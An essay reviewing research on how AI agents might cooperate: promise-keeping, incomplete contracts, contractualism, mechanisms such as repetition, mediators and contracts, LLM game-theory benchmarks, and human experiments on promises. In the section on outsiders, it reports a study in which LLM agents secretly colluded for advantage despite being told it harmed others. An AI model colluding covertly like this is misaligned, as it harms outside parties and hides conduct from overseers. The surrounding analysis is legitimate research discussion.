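Even a reliable promise-keeper has no promise to keep in the driver's situation. The same is true of many problems that involve large numbers of people. The Centre for Human Progress gives traffic jams, bank runs and depleted fisheries as examples of harm that people can produce while acting in good faith. Fishers who never promised to limit their catch can deplete a fishery without breaking a promise.

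Making an agreement also takes time and effort. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains 1 by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If negotiating would lower each player's payoff by more than 1, two promise-keepers would do better to defect without discussing it. Drivers who let each other merge out of courtesy don't need to negotiate. Software agents can exchange messages much faster than people can talk, so they could make agreements in many situations where people rely on courtesy, but they would first have to notice that there was something to agree about.

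Agreements that people do make rarely cover everything that can happen. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this problem, which economists and lawyers have studied for decades, to AI. Suppose someone agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties don't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the agreement doesn't state these exceptions. They could add terms for both events, but they can't think of every event, drafting terms takes effort, and some terms would depend on facts that no court could check. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) likewise concludes that nobody can specify in advance what an AI system should do in every case.

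Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward does not depend on vases. A woman hired to do the same job would walk around the vase, although her contract has no term about vases either. She knows that her employer might charge her for the damage or fire her, that other employers might hear of it, and that she would feel guilty or incompetent. She therefore treats the contract as if it included a term against breaking things, which lawyers call an implied term. An agent that cares only about keeping agreements lacks many of her motives for respecting that term.

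One could argue that keeping her word is enough, because she promised to do the job and doing it properly includes leaving the vase intact. An agent in her place would need to know what employers normally expect, but it would not need to feel guilty. This is a fair argument, but that knowledge is hard to supply because it depends on the situation. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people need urgently, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the injured people might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing all such norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want AI systems to be able to consult the norms of the community they work in, as the woman does.

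Knowing what others expect is not enough when one party stands to gain from a gap in the terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a party with private information may keep quiet about a missing term because raising it would reveal the information. A seller who knows that the road floods every spring might promise to send goods "by the usual road" without mentioning the floods. If the goods arrive a month late, he has still kept his promise. A promise-keeper with no sympathy or sense of fairness could seek out agreements like this one without ever breaking a promise.

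Training an agent to satisfy the stated terms of an agreement might teach it to neglect whatever those terms leave out. The stated terms are the easiest part for a tester to check, and economists have found that rewarding the easily measured part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. A teacher paid by test scores, for example, may spend less time on creative problem-solving.

### Outsiders and bad agreements

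Two shops that keep a promise not to undercut each other are cooperating at their customers' expense. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that cooperation among LLM agents is undesirable when it undermines useful competition or harms people outside the group. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) found that LLM agents secretly colluded when this gave them an advantage, even when they were told it was unfair and harmful to others.

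A stronger disposition to keep promises would make price-fixing agreements more dangerous. When two shops agree to keep prices high, each could gain by quietly cutting its price and taking the other's customers. That temptation to cheat protects the public, but two reliable promise-keepers would resist it and keep their prices high.

People do not think every promise is binding. Hume compares a badly wounded man who promises a surgeon money for a cure with one who promises money to a robber. Both promise out of fear, but people hold only the first to his word. Hume takes this as a sign that the obligation depends on the public interest, since the public gains if surgeons can rely on their patients' promises but loses if robbers can rely on those of their victims.

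Promises alone would not reliably produce the same result. The agent might first promise its maker that it would never help to harm outsiders, and treat any later promise that conflicted as void. It would then refuse to join a cartel. But the recipient of a promise can usually release the one who made it. If the maker owns one of the two shops, he may be glad to release the agent, and the customers cannot object, because the agent promised them nothing. To protect them reliably, the agent would have to care about not harming them even after its maker had released it.

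### The agreement they would have made

Agents might close these gaps by keeping the agreements they would have made, as well as those they did make. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems should work roughly this way. They start from contractualism, the view that people with different values can decide what to do by asking what they would all agree to under fair conditions. Since real negotiations are slow, a system would usually approximate one. It could imagine the negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or follow a rule that stands in for an earlier agreement. For example, if a town bans noise after 10 p.m. but all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, a system that understood the rule's purpose could allow an exception.

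Levine and colleagues suggest measuring how good an arrangement *x* is for everyone by multiplying the parties' gains:

∏ Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*)

Here Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*) is what agent *i* gets under the arrangement minus what it would get without cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 without cooperation. If both cooperate, each gains 1, and the product of their gains is 1 × 1 = 1. If both defect, the product is 0. If only one defects, that player gains 2 while the other loses 1, and the product is −2. Two agents that had no chance to talk could both work out that they would have agreed to cooperate.

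To see whether LLMs can reason in this way, Levine and colleagues wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might encounter. In half of them, the agent could benefit everyone only by breaking a common rule, such as the one against opening a colleague's protected file without permission when nobody can reach him. Models told to apply rules did much worse in these cases than in the other half, where they did well. Models told to imagine a negotiation were nearly perfect in both halves, but needed the longest answers. The researchers had used the contractualist solution to decide which answers were correct, so the result shows that the models could follow the method but not whether the method is a good one. The Centre for Human Progress cites work by Tennant and colleagues (2026) in which four leading models changed their moral judgements in up to 22 per cent of cases when the same considerations came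 in a different order. Models' judgements may therefore be unstable, and two agents that imagined the same negotiation might reach different agreements.

Working out a hypothetical agreement requires some standard of fairness. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements that rest on deception, manipulation or coercion, and require that each party expect to benefit. The agents also need a way to divide the gains. If two agents arrange a joint delivery and receive an unexpected $10 refund that their agreement doesn't cover, one method is to choose the split whose shares have the largest product. This favours equal shares, because 5 × 5 = 25, while a split of nine to one gives only 9. An agent that looked only at the total would be indifferent, because the total is $10 either way. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that others would use the total, or would ask whether anyone could reasonably reject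 the arrangement. The answer also depends on whom the agent counts as a party. The two shops both gain from their cartel, but if the agent counts the customers, some parties lose and would never have agreed.

None of this yet makes fairness a second motive. Two promise-keepers could agree at the outset to settle any unforeseen case as they would have in a fair negotiation. When the refund arrived, each would accept half only because it had promised to follow that standard, much as an employee may apply a company policy she does not care about.

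This does not work for people who never joined such an agreement. Nobody has promised anything to the owner of the dented car or to the cartel's customers. An agent that keeps only the agreements it has actually made can calculate what these people would have agreed to, but it has no reason to act on the result. An agent that did act on it would care about treating people in ways they could have accepted, which is a concern for fairness. It would then have two motives, still far fewer than Trivers lists. It could treat outsiders fairly without feeling gratitude or anger, or minding what anyone thought of it.

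## The case that rules and incentives matter more than motives

A driver who cares about fairness would leave a note after denting a parked car. A driver who cares only about money would do the same if the street had a camera and the fine for driving away were higher than the cost of the repair. On the view that rules and incentives matter most, the camera is the better investment because it works on everyone who uses the street, without anyone having to learn their motives.

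*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that reciprocity and enforcing norms are often not enough to sustain cooperation, but that changing the structure of the dilemma may still be possible. Police and courts do this for violence, and have greatly reduced it.

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde applies the argument to AI agents. Agents from different companies, serving users with different goals, may meet on platforms whose designers have little control over the agents' aims. A developer can train its own agents to behave morally, but an open platform also admits agents whose developers did not. Agents that give up some of their own payoff may also be outcompeted by agents that don't. Relying on promise-keeping raises the same difficulty, since designers cannot assume that every agent is disposed to keep its promises.

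Tewolde therefore proposes changing the rules, rather than the agents' goals, so that cooperating serves those goals. Tewolde calls such changes cooperation mechanisms and describes them as "morality-agnostic" because they do not require an agent to value anyone else's welfare.

### Meeting the same partner again

The simplest mechanism is to let the same two players meet repeatedly. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma, another follows with probability δ. Each player uses a strategy called a grim trigger, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever.

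If you always cooperate with such a partner, you can expect

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

If you defect now, you get 3 in this round and 1 in every later round, which comes to

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. In terms of the payoffs, the condition is

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

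Cheating gains you one point now and loses you one point in every later round, so you gain nothing overall by cheating if you expect at least one later round on average. When the chance of another round is 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 points and cheating is worth 7. No milder punishment would sustain cooperation at a lower chance of another round, because a partner cannot hold you below 1 point per round.

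Incentives can sustain cooperation only if the players don't know when the game will end. If both know that the tenth round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. They will then defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two promise-keepers who had agreed to cooperate for ten rounds would not have this problem.

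The condition also doesn't guarantee that cooperation will start. If your partner always defects, your best reply is to defect too, no matter how likely another round is.

### Records, mediators and contracts

Players who change partners every round can use a shared record instead. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule under which everyone starts in good standing and loses it permanently by defecting against a partner in good standing. Players cooperate when both are in good standing and otherwise defect. As before, a cheat gains one point immediately and loses one in each later round, so the threshold is still 1/2, but δ is now the chance of another round with any partner. Players must know whom their partner defected against as well as how often, because defecting against a player in bad standing is not an offence.

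A mediator is a trusted third party to which agents can hand their decision, and which acts according to who else has done so. Suppose Bill and Rose can each leave their cap with a shopkeeper. If he has both caps, he swaps them. If he has only one, he gives it back. In the prisoner's dilemma, this mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Your own payoffs are then:

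| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates directly | Partner defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **You cooperate directly** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **You defect directly** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the other two choices, and it is better than both if your partner also delegates. This holds only if the mediator follows the right plan. If Rose could get Bill's cap without leaving hers, the shopkeeper would only be helping her cheat him. Under the right plan, Bill never holds Rose's cap while he still has his own, so the situation that gave Gauthier so much trouble does not arise.

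Contracts change the payoffs directly. The damages rule described earlier, under which a lone defector owes the partner 2, is one example. Tewolde and colleagues use a more general form, in which a contract attaches a payment between the players to each action. Suppose whoever cooperates collects *t* points from the other player. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each keeps 2. A lone cooperator gets 0 + *t*, a lone defector gets 3 − *t*, and two defectors get 1 each. Cooperating is better against a cooperator if 2 > 3 − *t*, and better against a defector if *t* > 1. Both conditions hold for any payment above one point. With a payment of 1.5, the table becomes:

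| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 for you, 2 for your partner | 1.5 for you, 1.5 for your partner |
| **You defect** | 1.5 for you, 1.5 for your partner | 1 for you, 1 for your partner |

Both players have to sign an agreement on payments. Tewolde and colleagues cite an earlier proof that payments each side commits to on its own do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The players also need something whose value they can transfer. If Rose is attached to her cap because it was her grandfather's, it would make a poor payment, since no one else will value it as much as she does.

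Sometimes the prospect of a payment is enough to secure cooperation. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give the example of two companies that must choose a communication format for their negotiating agents. Both lose if the formats differ, but each prefers a different one. A platform offers a large bonus to either company if it picks free-form language while the other picks the structured format. Free-form language is then the better choice for each company whatever the other does, so both pick it and the platform pays nothing. This works only if the companies believe the platform would pay.

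### Six models in four dilemmas

CoopEval tests how well LLMs use these mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas, beginning with the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

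In the public goods game, each of three players has one point and can keep it or put it in a common pot. The pot grows by half and the players share it equally. A point in the pot returns only half a point to the player who gave it, but if everyone contributes, each ends with 1.5 points.

In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. If they differ, the seller who named the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. A seller can earn 6 by naming 4 when the other names 5. The other seller can reason in the same way, and repeated undercutting brings both down to 2.

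In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust another $4 to a partner who already holds $1 of the investor's money. The partner quadruples whatever it holds and, without seeing the investor's decision, chooses whether to share the proceeds equally. If both cooperate, each gets $10. If the investor hands over the $4 and the partner keeps everything, the partner gets $20 and the investor gets nothing. If neither cooperates, each gets $4.

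The researchers told every model to maximise its own points. They did not name the games, and they gave the actions neutral labels such as A0 and A1 to make the models less likely to repeat a textbook answer. In games between fixed opponents, they ran every combination of models three times. The experiment produced more than 50,000 decisions.

The repetition setup gave each model a record of the last three rounds and a 0.8 probability that another would follow, which is above the threshold of one half. The reputation setup paired models with random partners. One version showed each partner's recent games, and a fuller version added the records of that partner's earlier partners and of those partners' earlier partners.

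The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, and a random draw broke ties. Each proposed mediator specified what it would do for each possible number of players who delegated to it. Each proposed contract specified a payment for each action and took effect only if every player signed.

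In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues also proved that if a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers, each of these mechanisms allows an equilibrium with the payoffs of the better outcome. For repetition and the fuller version of reputation, another round must be likely enough. The equilibrium also has to hold from every later point in the game, including points that play would not normally reach, which rules out threats that nobody would want to carry out.

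The proof uses versions of the grim trigger. With a mediator, for instance, everyone votes for the right plan, delegates if it wins, and defects if any other plan wins. But the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to refuse to sign and defect, so the models still had to reach the better one.

### The scores

The researchers combined the four games by putting the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The table below also gives average points in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection brings 1 point and mutual cooperation brings 2.

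| Mechanism | Score over four games | Score after selection | Points in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.072 | 0.021 | 1.10 |
| **Repetition** | 0.587 | 0.992 | 1.77 |
| **Reputation, partner's own record** | 0.321 | not tested | 1.41 |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 0.227 | not tested | 1.36 |
| **Mediation** | 0.695 | 1.000 | 1.83 |
| **Contracts** | 0.801 | 0.999 | 1.84 |

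Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated often. Reputation was the least effective mechanism, perhaps because the records were hard for the models to interpret.

Contracts' lead over repetition depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition, mediation and contracts scored within a tenth of a point of one another. In the public goods game, contracts scored about 0.88 on the common scale, mediation 0.47 and repetition 0.33. One likely reason is that with three players, you can punish a free-rider only by withholding your own contribution, which also hurts the player who contributed, whereas a contract can charge the free-rider alone. In the trust game, repetition scored higher than contracts, at about 0.89 to 0.78, so a different choice of games could have produced a different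 winner.

Most models were good at drafting terms. About 81 per cent of the contracts they proposed for the prisoner's dilemma, and 94 per cent of those for the public goods game, made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did. In most groups, at least one proposal won everyone's approval, so a single competent drafter was often enough. The weaker models had more trouble using what the others had designed. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating to the mediator was its best move but still chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable".

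Contracts sometimes helped one player and hurt another. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1 it would have had if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than it would have had under full cooperation. Claude's results varied widely between repeats, so the size of its loss is uncertain. A contract guarantees only that the players carry out its terms, and a player can still agree to bad terms.

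### When successful models spread

The first set of scores is based on equal shares of all six models. In a real market, people would probably switch to the models that earned more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary biology. They started with equal shares and, over 1,000 steps, increased the shares of the models that earned more than the others when matched against the current mix of models. The models did not learn during the test, so only their shares changed.

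Without a mechanism, selection lowered the average score from 0.072 to 0.021. GPT-4o lost points by cooperating with models that defected, so it died out. With a mechanism, the models that cooperated reliably earned more and spread, and the score rose to 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracts. The test could not cover reputation, because players who constantly change partners do not produce a fixed payoff for each pairing of models.

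This strongly supports the idea that incentives can substitute for motives, because the pressure that eliminated the one cooperative model now favoured cooperation. However, the simulation could select only from the same six models, none of which was designed or trained to exploit these mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues leave tests of such specialised agents to future work.

### What the contracts show about promises

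An enforced agreement had the highest initial score of any mechanism. Once every model had signed, the program running the experiment transferred the points, so a model that defected received less. Under a well-drafted contract, a promise-breaker would have cooperated for the same reason as the other models. The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. When another LLM sorted their reasons into categories, the most common were maximising their own payoff and finding an equilibrium, and they hardly ever mentioned conforming to a social norm.

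The experiment does not show that promises fail, because the models had no chance to make unenforced ones. Tewolde and colleagues left out cheap talk, meaning communication that binds no one, because defection remains the dominant choice with it. But that is true only of agents that choose according to the payoffs, as the researchers had told these models to do. Other experiments would have to test whether LLM agents keep unenforced promises.

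Someone who believes in promise-keeping could even find the results encouraging. The models proposed terms that benefited everyone, and they recognised and signed good proposals from others. If they had also reliably kept their agreements, they would have reached the same outcome without any transfers.

### A market where contracts did worse

Tewolde warns against judging whole families of mechanisms by these scores, because the experiment tested only one or two versions of each, in stylised games. Mediation and contracts may have succeeded partly because a vote settled on a single proposal, whereas players in the reputation games had no way to agree on what counted as bad conduct.

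In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) got a different ranking in a simulated market. Each of their 18 agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3, could produce one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two. An agent that received an offer could deliver its side of the trade, refuse, or take the goods and deliver nothing. The agents could always talk to one another and remember how past partners had behaved. Over 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added 16 programmed cheats in three batches and measured how well the original agents did.

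The original agents accumulated an average of 1,556 points with mediation, 1,209 when they could only talk, and 1,130 with contracts. The penalty for breaking a contract was 6 points, twice the value of a traded unit, yet agents broke 21 per cent of the contracts that fell due (708 of 3,330). They also completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with talk alone. Ng and Shen blame the extra steps of proposing, reviewing and signing each contract, which gave agents more chances to refuse. Delegating to the mediator took one action and was free.

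The condition with an option to punish had the lowest score, at 685 points. An agent could give up one point to take three from a cheat, but Ng and Shen think the agents mostly left the punishing to others. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, with one model, so the small gap between the contract and talk-only conditions could be chance. The agents that could only talk also met the same neighbours for 200 rounds and knew who had cheated them, so they already had most of the benefits of repeated interaction.

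Contracts were also unusually easy to write in CoopEval, because they needed only one number for each action. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes a test in which LLM agents negotiate contracts ranging from formal terms to ordinary language. The agents performed poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions.

### Who enforces the rules

In both CoopEval and the simulated market, a computer program carried out the mediator's plan and collected the payments, and the agents had no reason to doubt it. In practice, someone has to fill that role. Madmon and Tennenholtz point out that a commercial platform that already charges for its services can adjust its prices to reward or penalise certain choices. Open-source systems and decentralised networks often have no authority that can impose payments.

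The enforcer also has to be trustworthy. A shopkeeper who holds Bill's cap and Rose's cap could keep both. If they rely on his honesty, their arrangement still depends on a promise-keeper, though only one.

Supporters of incentives can reply that the shopkeeper need not care about honesty if acting honestly pays him. Suppose he charges 0.1 for each swap and could sell two stolen caps for 3, but a theft would end his business. He does at least as well by staying honest if he expects 30 or more swaps, including this one. This is the repeated game again, with the shopkeeper as a player. The weakness in this reply is that a valuable enough pair of caps would tempt him however good his business was.

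They can also reply that some mechanisms need no enforcer. Tewolde and colleagues note that repetition is decentralised and depends on no outside commitment, and it reached 0.992 after selection. Other mechanisms may need an enforcer only for a time. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), researchers trained a planning program to give simple learning agents incentives to cooperate. In some games the agents kept cooperating after the researchers turned the planner off, while other games required continued but increasingly rare intervention.

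These replies apply when partners will meet again or when a platform controls the payments. Two strangers who meet once without a platform can still rely only on each other's word.

An enforcer must also decide which agreements to enforce. A mechanism that works whatever the agents' values will also work for a cartel, and Tewolde lists collusion at others' expense among the risks still to study. Courts refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, but they need some idea of the public interest to do this. A system can therefore work without moral agents only if someone has built moral judgments into its rules.

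### Conduct that no rule can reach

Even a perfect enforcer can act only on what it can observe. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) describes two firms whose AI agents develop software together. A contract can stop either agent from contributing nothing. But if no one can check how hard an agent works, the contract cannot require high effort, and two selfish agents will both put in low effort. Both firms end up worse off than they could have been.

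Huang and colleagues generalise the example by treating a contract's language as a way of sorting situations into groups. A rule can distinguish between groups but not between situations within a group, so no rule is right for a whole group when the best conduct varies within it. They prove that if every available rule leaves some situations in which the best conduct is not an equilibrium for selfish agents, then some welfare is lost whichever rule a designer chooses.

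The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so the dispute is over how often the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when contracts can cover everything, or when payments can be unlimited and tied to the right outcome. They consider complete contracts unrealistic, and the example of the robot and the vase suggests they are right about many everyday jobs.

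Their remedy is to build agents that care about others. Such an agent maximises

*u* + λ*W*,

where *u* is its own payoff, *W* is the sum of everyone's payoffs, and λ measures how much it cares about that sum. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 4λ to this agent and defecting is worth 3 + 3λ. If the partner defects, the values are 3λ and 1 + 2λ. Cooperating is better in both cases when λ is greater than 1, which means that the agent counts a point for its partner as more than half a point for itself. In simulations in which LLM agents shared a limited resource, Huang and colleagues found that agents with instructions to care about others gained more as a group than selfish ones and overused the resource less, under every type of contract they tried.

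A disposition to keep promises would solve part of the same problem. An agent that had promised high effort would deliver it even though no court could tell whether it had. This works when the agents know what they agreed to and only the enforcer can't tell whether they did it, but not when nobody foresaw the situation.

Selfish agents can exploit agents that care about others, and Huang and colleagues say that the gains depend on being able to certify to others that an agent is cooperative. Someone must also want to deploy such agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz treat that decision as a game between the agents' owners, and show that it can leave both owners worse off than if they had cooperated, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In one of their examples, two owners would get 3.91 and 4.23 if both chose expensive, capable models and the second gave up a tool that improves its bargaining position.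 But each owner does better with a cheap model whatever the other does, and the second also gains by keeping the tool, so they end up with 3.90 each.

They propose applying incentives to the owners. Using records of bargaining between 13 LLMs, they calculated the effect of a platform that recommends a pair of models and gives vouchers to owners when both follow the recommendation. The combined payoff would rise by about 30 per cent, and the vouchers would cost about a tenth of the original combined payoff. The calculation was about bargaining performance, and nobody has yet shown that a similar scheme would lead owners to choose agents that keep their word.

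## What experiments with people show about promises, reciprocity and reputation

Tewolde and colleagues did not let their models make promises that nobody would enforce. Psychologists and economists have allowed people to make such promises since at least the 1970s, often in games that strangers play once for real money. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, report that meeting and talking first raises cooperation by an average of 40 percentage points. Pooled over 45 estimates, communication increases cooperation in social dilemmas by about one standard deviation. The effect is larger when people talk face to face (1.21) than when they write to each other (0.46).

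Promises may explain only part of this. People who talk also learn what the other person is like and may begin to care what happens to that person.

### A promise to a stranger

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, paired students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, for a single game. If the first player stays out, each gets $5. If she goes in, the second player chooses between taking $14, which leaves her with nothing, and rolling a die. If he rolls, he gets $10, and she gets $12 unless the die shows a one. Rolling is therefore worth $10 to her on average and costs him $4. If she gets nothing, she cannot tell whether he took the $14 or rolled a one.

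In some sessions, the second player could write the first player a message before they played. Without messages, 20 of 45 second players (44 per cent) chose to roll. With messages, 28 of 42 (67 per cent) did. The share of pairs in which the first player went in and the second chose to roll rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Charness and Dufwenberg then raised the payoff for staying out to $7 each, and messages still increased the share of second players who chose to roll from 25 to 49 per cent.

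When the first player wrote the message instead, only 39 per cent of second players rolled, so contact alone did not produce the effect. The message had to come from the second player, who would be tempted not to roll. Of the 48 second players who wrote that they would roll, 38 did (79 per cent), compared with 14 of the 43 who could have written this but did not (33 per cent). That gap overstates the effect of promising, because people who already meant to roll had more reason to say so.

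Reputation does not seem to explain these results. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repeat of the experiment, designed to remove any concern about what an outside observer would think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

Reciprocity explains them even less well. If the first player goes in without hearing from the second, she takes a risk, and he might see that as a kindness and want to repay it. If he has promised to roll and she believes him, she goes in because she expects to make money. He then has less kindness to repay, so a player moved only by reciprocity would be less likely to roll after promising.

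### Disappointing someone or breaking one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg propose that people keep promises because of guilt aversion, a wish to avoid the guilt of giving others less than they expect. Suppose the second player thinks that the first puts the chance of his rolling at *q*. She then expects 10*q* dollars on average, and he lets her down by that amount if he keeps the money. If *g* measures how much guilt he feels for each dollar of disappointment, he rolls when

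14 − 10*gq* < 10, which means *gq* > 0.4.

If a man's *g* is 0.5 and he thinks she puts the chance at 0.6, *gq* is 0.3 and he keeps the money. If his promise raises her estimate to 0.9, and he knows it, *gq* is 0.45 and he rolls, but only because the promise changed what she expects.

The players' guesses fit this account. In every version of the game, second players who rolled thought the first players expected more of them. In the $5 version with messages from the second player, those who rolled put this expectation at 73 per cent on average, compared with 45 per cent for those who kept the money. But the decision to roll could have shaped the guess, since someone who intends to roll may assume that other people can predict it.

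The alternative is that people care about keeping their word whatever anyone expects, which is closer to a disposition to keep promises. An agent with only guilt aversion would break a promise that nobody had believed, and would feel bound by expectations it had done nothing to create.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two explanations. He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, exchange short messages in pairs before they knew which of them would decide. Most promised to roll. The computer then chose one of them to decide between keeping 14 euros and rolling the die, with the same payoffs as before. In half of the pairs, it also moved the decider to a new partner, who had been writing to somebody else. Only the decider knew about the switch, and he could read the new partner's earlier messages. A decider could therefore face someone who expected him to roll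 because another person had promised to.

Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73 per cent of the time for the person they had promised, but only 54 per cent of the time for a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. They thought both partners expected about the same of them, so a wish to avoid disappointing others does not by itself explain the difference. When the new partner had received no promise, the figure was 52 per cent, so another person's promise had almost no effect.

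Vanberg concludes that people care about keeping their own promises. He adds that the feeling involved may still be guilt, but over failing an obligation rather than disappointing an expectation. However, his players had exchanged promises, which is close to making an agreement, and the decider's partner had not chosen to trust him. The result may therefore not fully apply to the one-sided promises in the earlier game.

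The wording of a promise also matters. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced free messages with a ready-made promise that players could either send or withhold. Players then behaved much as they had when they could not send messages. People apparently consider a ready-made promise less binding than one they write themselves, whereas a promise-keeping agent would treat the two as equally binding.

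### How much of the effect of talking comes from promises

He and colleagues tried to measure how much promises contribute to cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma, whose payoffs of 12, 8, 4 and 0 are four times the 3, 2, 1 and 0 used here. They recruited 334 people in Amsterdam and analysed the choices of 276, with most of the exclusions being pairs who had broken the rules. One group met only after choosing, so that its members had the same reason as the others to worry about being recognised later. Another group met for ten seconds in silence before choosing. The other two groups talked for two minutes, but one of them was forbidden to say anything that could become a lie depending on what the speaker chose, which ruled out promises.

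| Before choosing, the players | People who cooperated | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| **Did not meet** | 21% | 4% |
| **Met in silence** | 24% | 8% |
| **Talked without promising** | 43% | 22% |
| **Talked freely** | 77% | 68% |

Seeing the other person made no clear difference to cooperation. Conversation without promises raised cooperation 19 points above its level after a silent meeting, and allowing promises raised it another 34. Of the 61 people who made a promise when they could, 54 kept it. Only 3 of the 13 who made none cooperated. A separate test had classified participants as selfish or social. Selfish people cooperated much less than social ones when they had not met their partner, but this difference shrank or disappeared in the other groups.

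A promise can bind the person who makes it and also persuade the listener that cooperating is safe. To separate these effects, He and colleagues asked participants how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate. In the three groups without promises, people who were more optimistic about their partner cooperated more. The researchers used this pattern to predict how often the fourth group would have cooperated if its members had been just as optimistic but not bound by their own promises. The prediction was 62.4 per cent, 14.6 points below the actual figure. They therefore credit commitment with about 26 per cent of the 56-point effect of talking, and attribute the other 74 per cent to people recognising partners who were likely to cooperate.

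This division depends on what people said about their partners after making their own choices, and someone who has just defected may call the partner untrustworthy as an excuse. The division also understates what promises contribute. A partner's promise is good evidence only because most people keep their promises, so some of the recognition also depends on promise-keeping. The direct effect of being bound was about 15 points, and the full effect of allowing promises was 34.

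After talking freely, people rated partners who later cooperated as 37 percentage points more likely to cooperate than partners who later defected. The difference was 16 points after conversation without promises and about 2 points after a silent meeting. People are therefore somewhat "translucent", as Gauthier assumed, but mainly when they can say what they intend to do.

He and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ismayilov and Potters (2014), in which people tended to keep a promise even when they knew it had never reached their partner. But people who had exchanged only irrelevant messages were about equally trustworthy. Ismayilov and Potters concluded that trustworthy people are more likely to make promises, and that making a promise does not make people more trustworthy. The 34-point difference in Amsterdam is hard to explain that way, because the experimenters decided who was allowed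 to promise.

### Why willing people stop contributing

The participants in Amsterdam who cooperated because they expected their partner to cooperate were conditional cooperators, people who are willing to cooperate if others do. Conditional cooperation resembles direct reciprocity, but a conditional cooperator can respond to what they expect from others before anyone has acted.

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured how common it is for people to give more when others do, using a public goods game with 44 students in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Every token contributed paid 0.4 to each member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the group received 1.6 in total. The students stated how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others, knowing that these answers might determine their earnings. About half would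 give more when the others gave more, and about a third would give nothing regardless of what the others gave.

When people play a public goods game repeatedly without talking, they typically contribute about half of what they have at first, and contributions then fall toward zero. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) measured people's willingness to cooperate in one experiment and used it to predict what they would do in repeated games. They found that conditional cooperators on average match only part of what others give, which is enough to make contributions fall even in a group without free riders. When free riders are present, their conduct also discourages everyone else from contributing.

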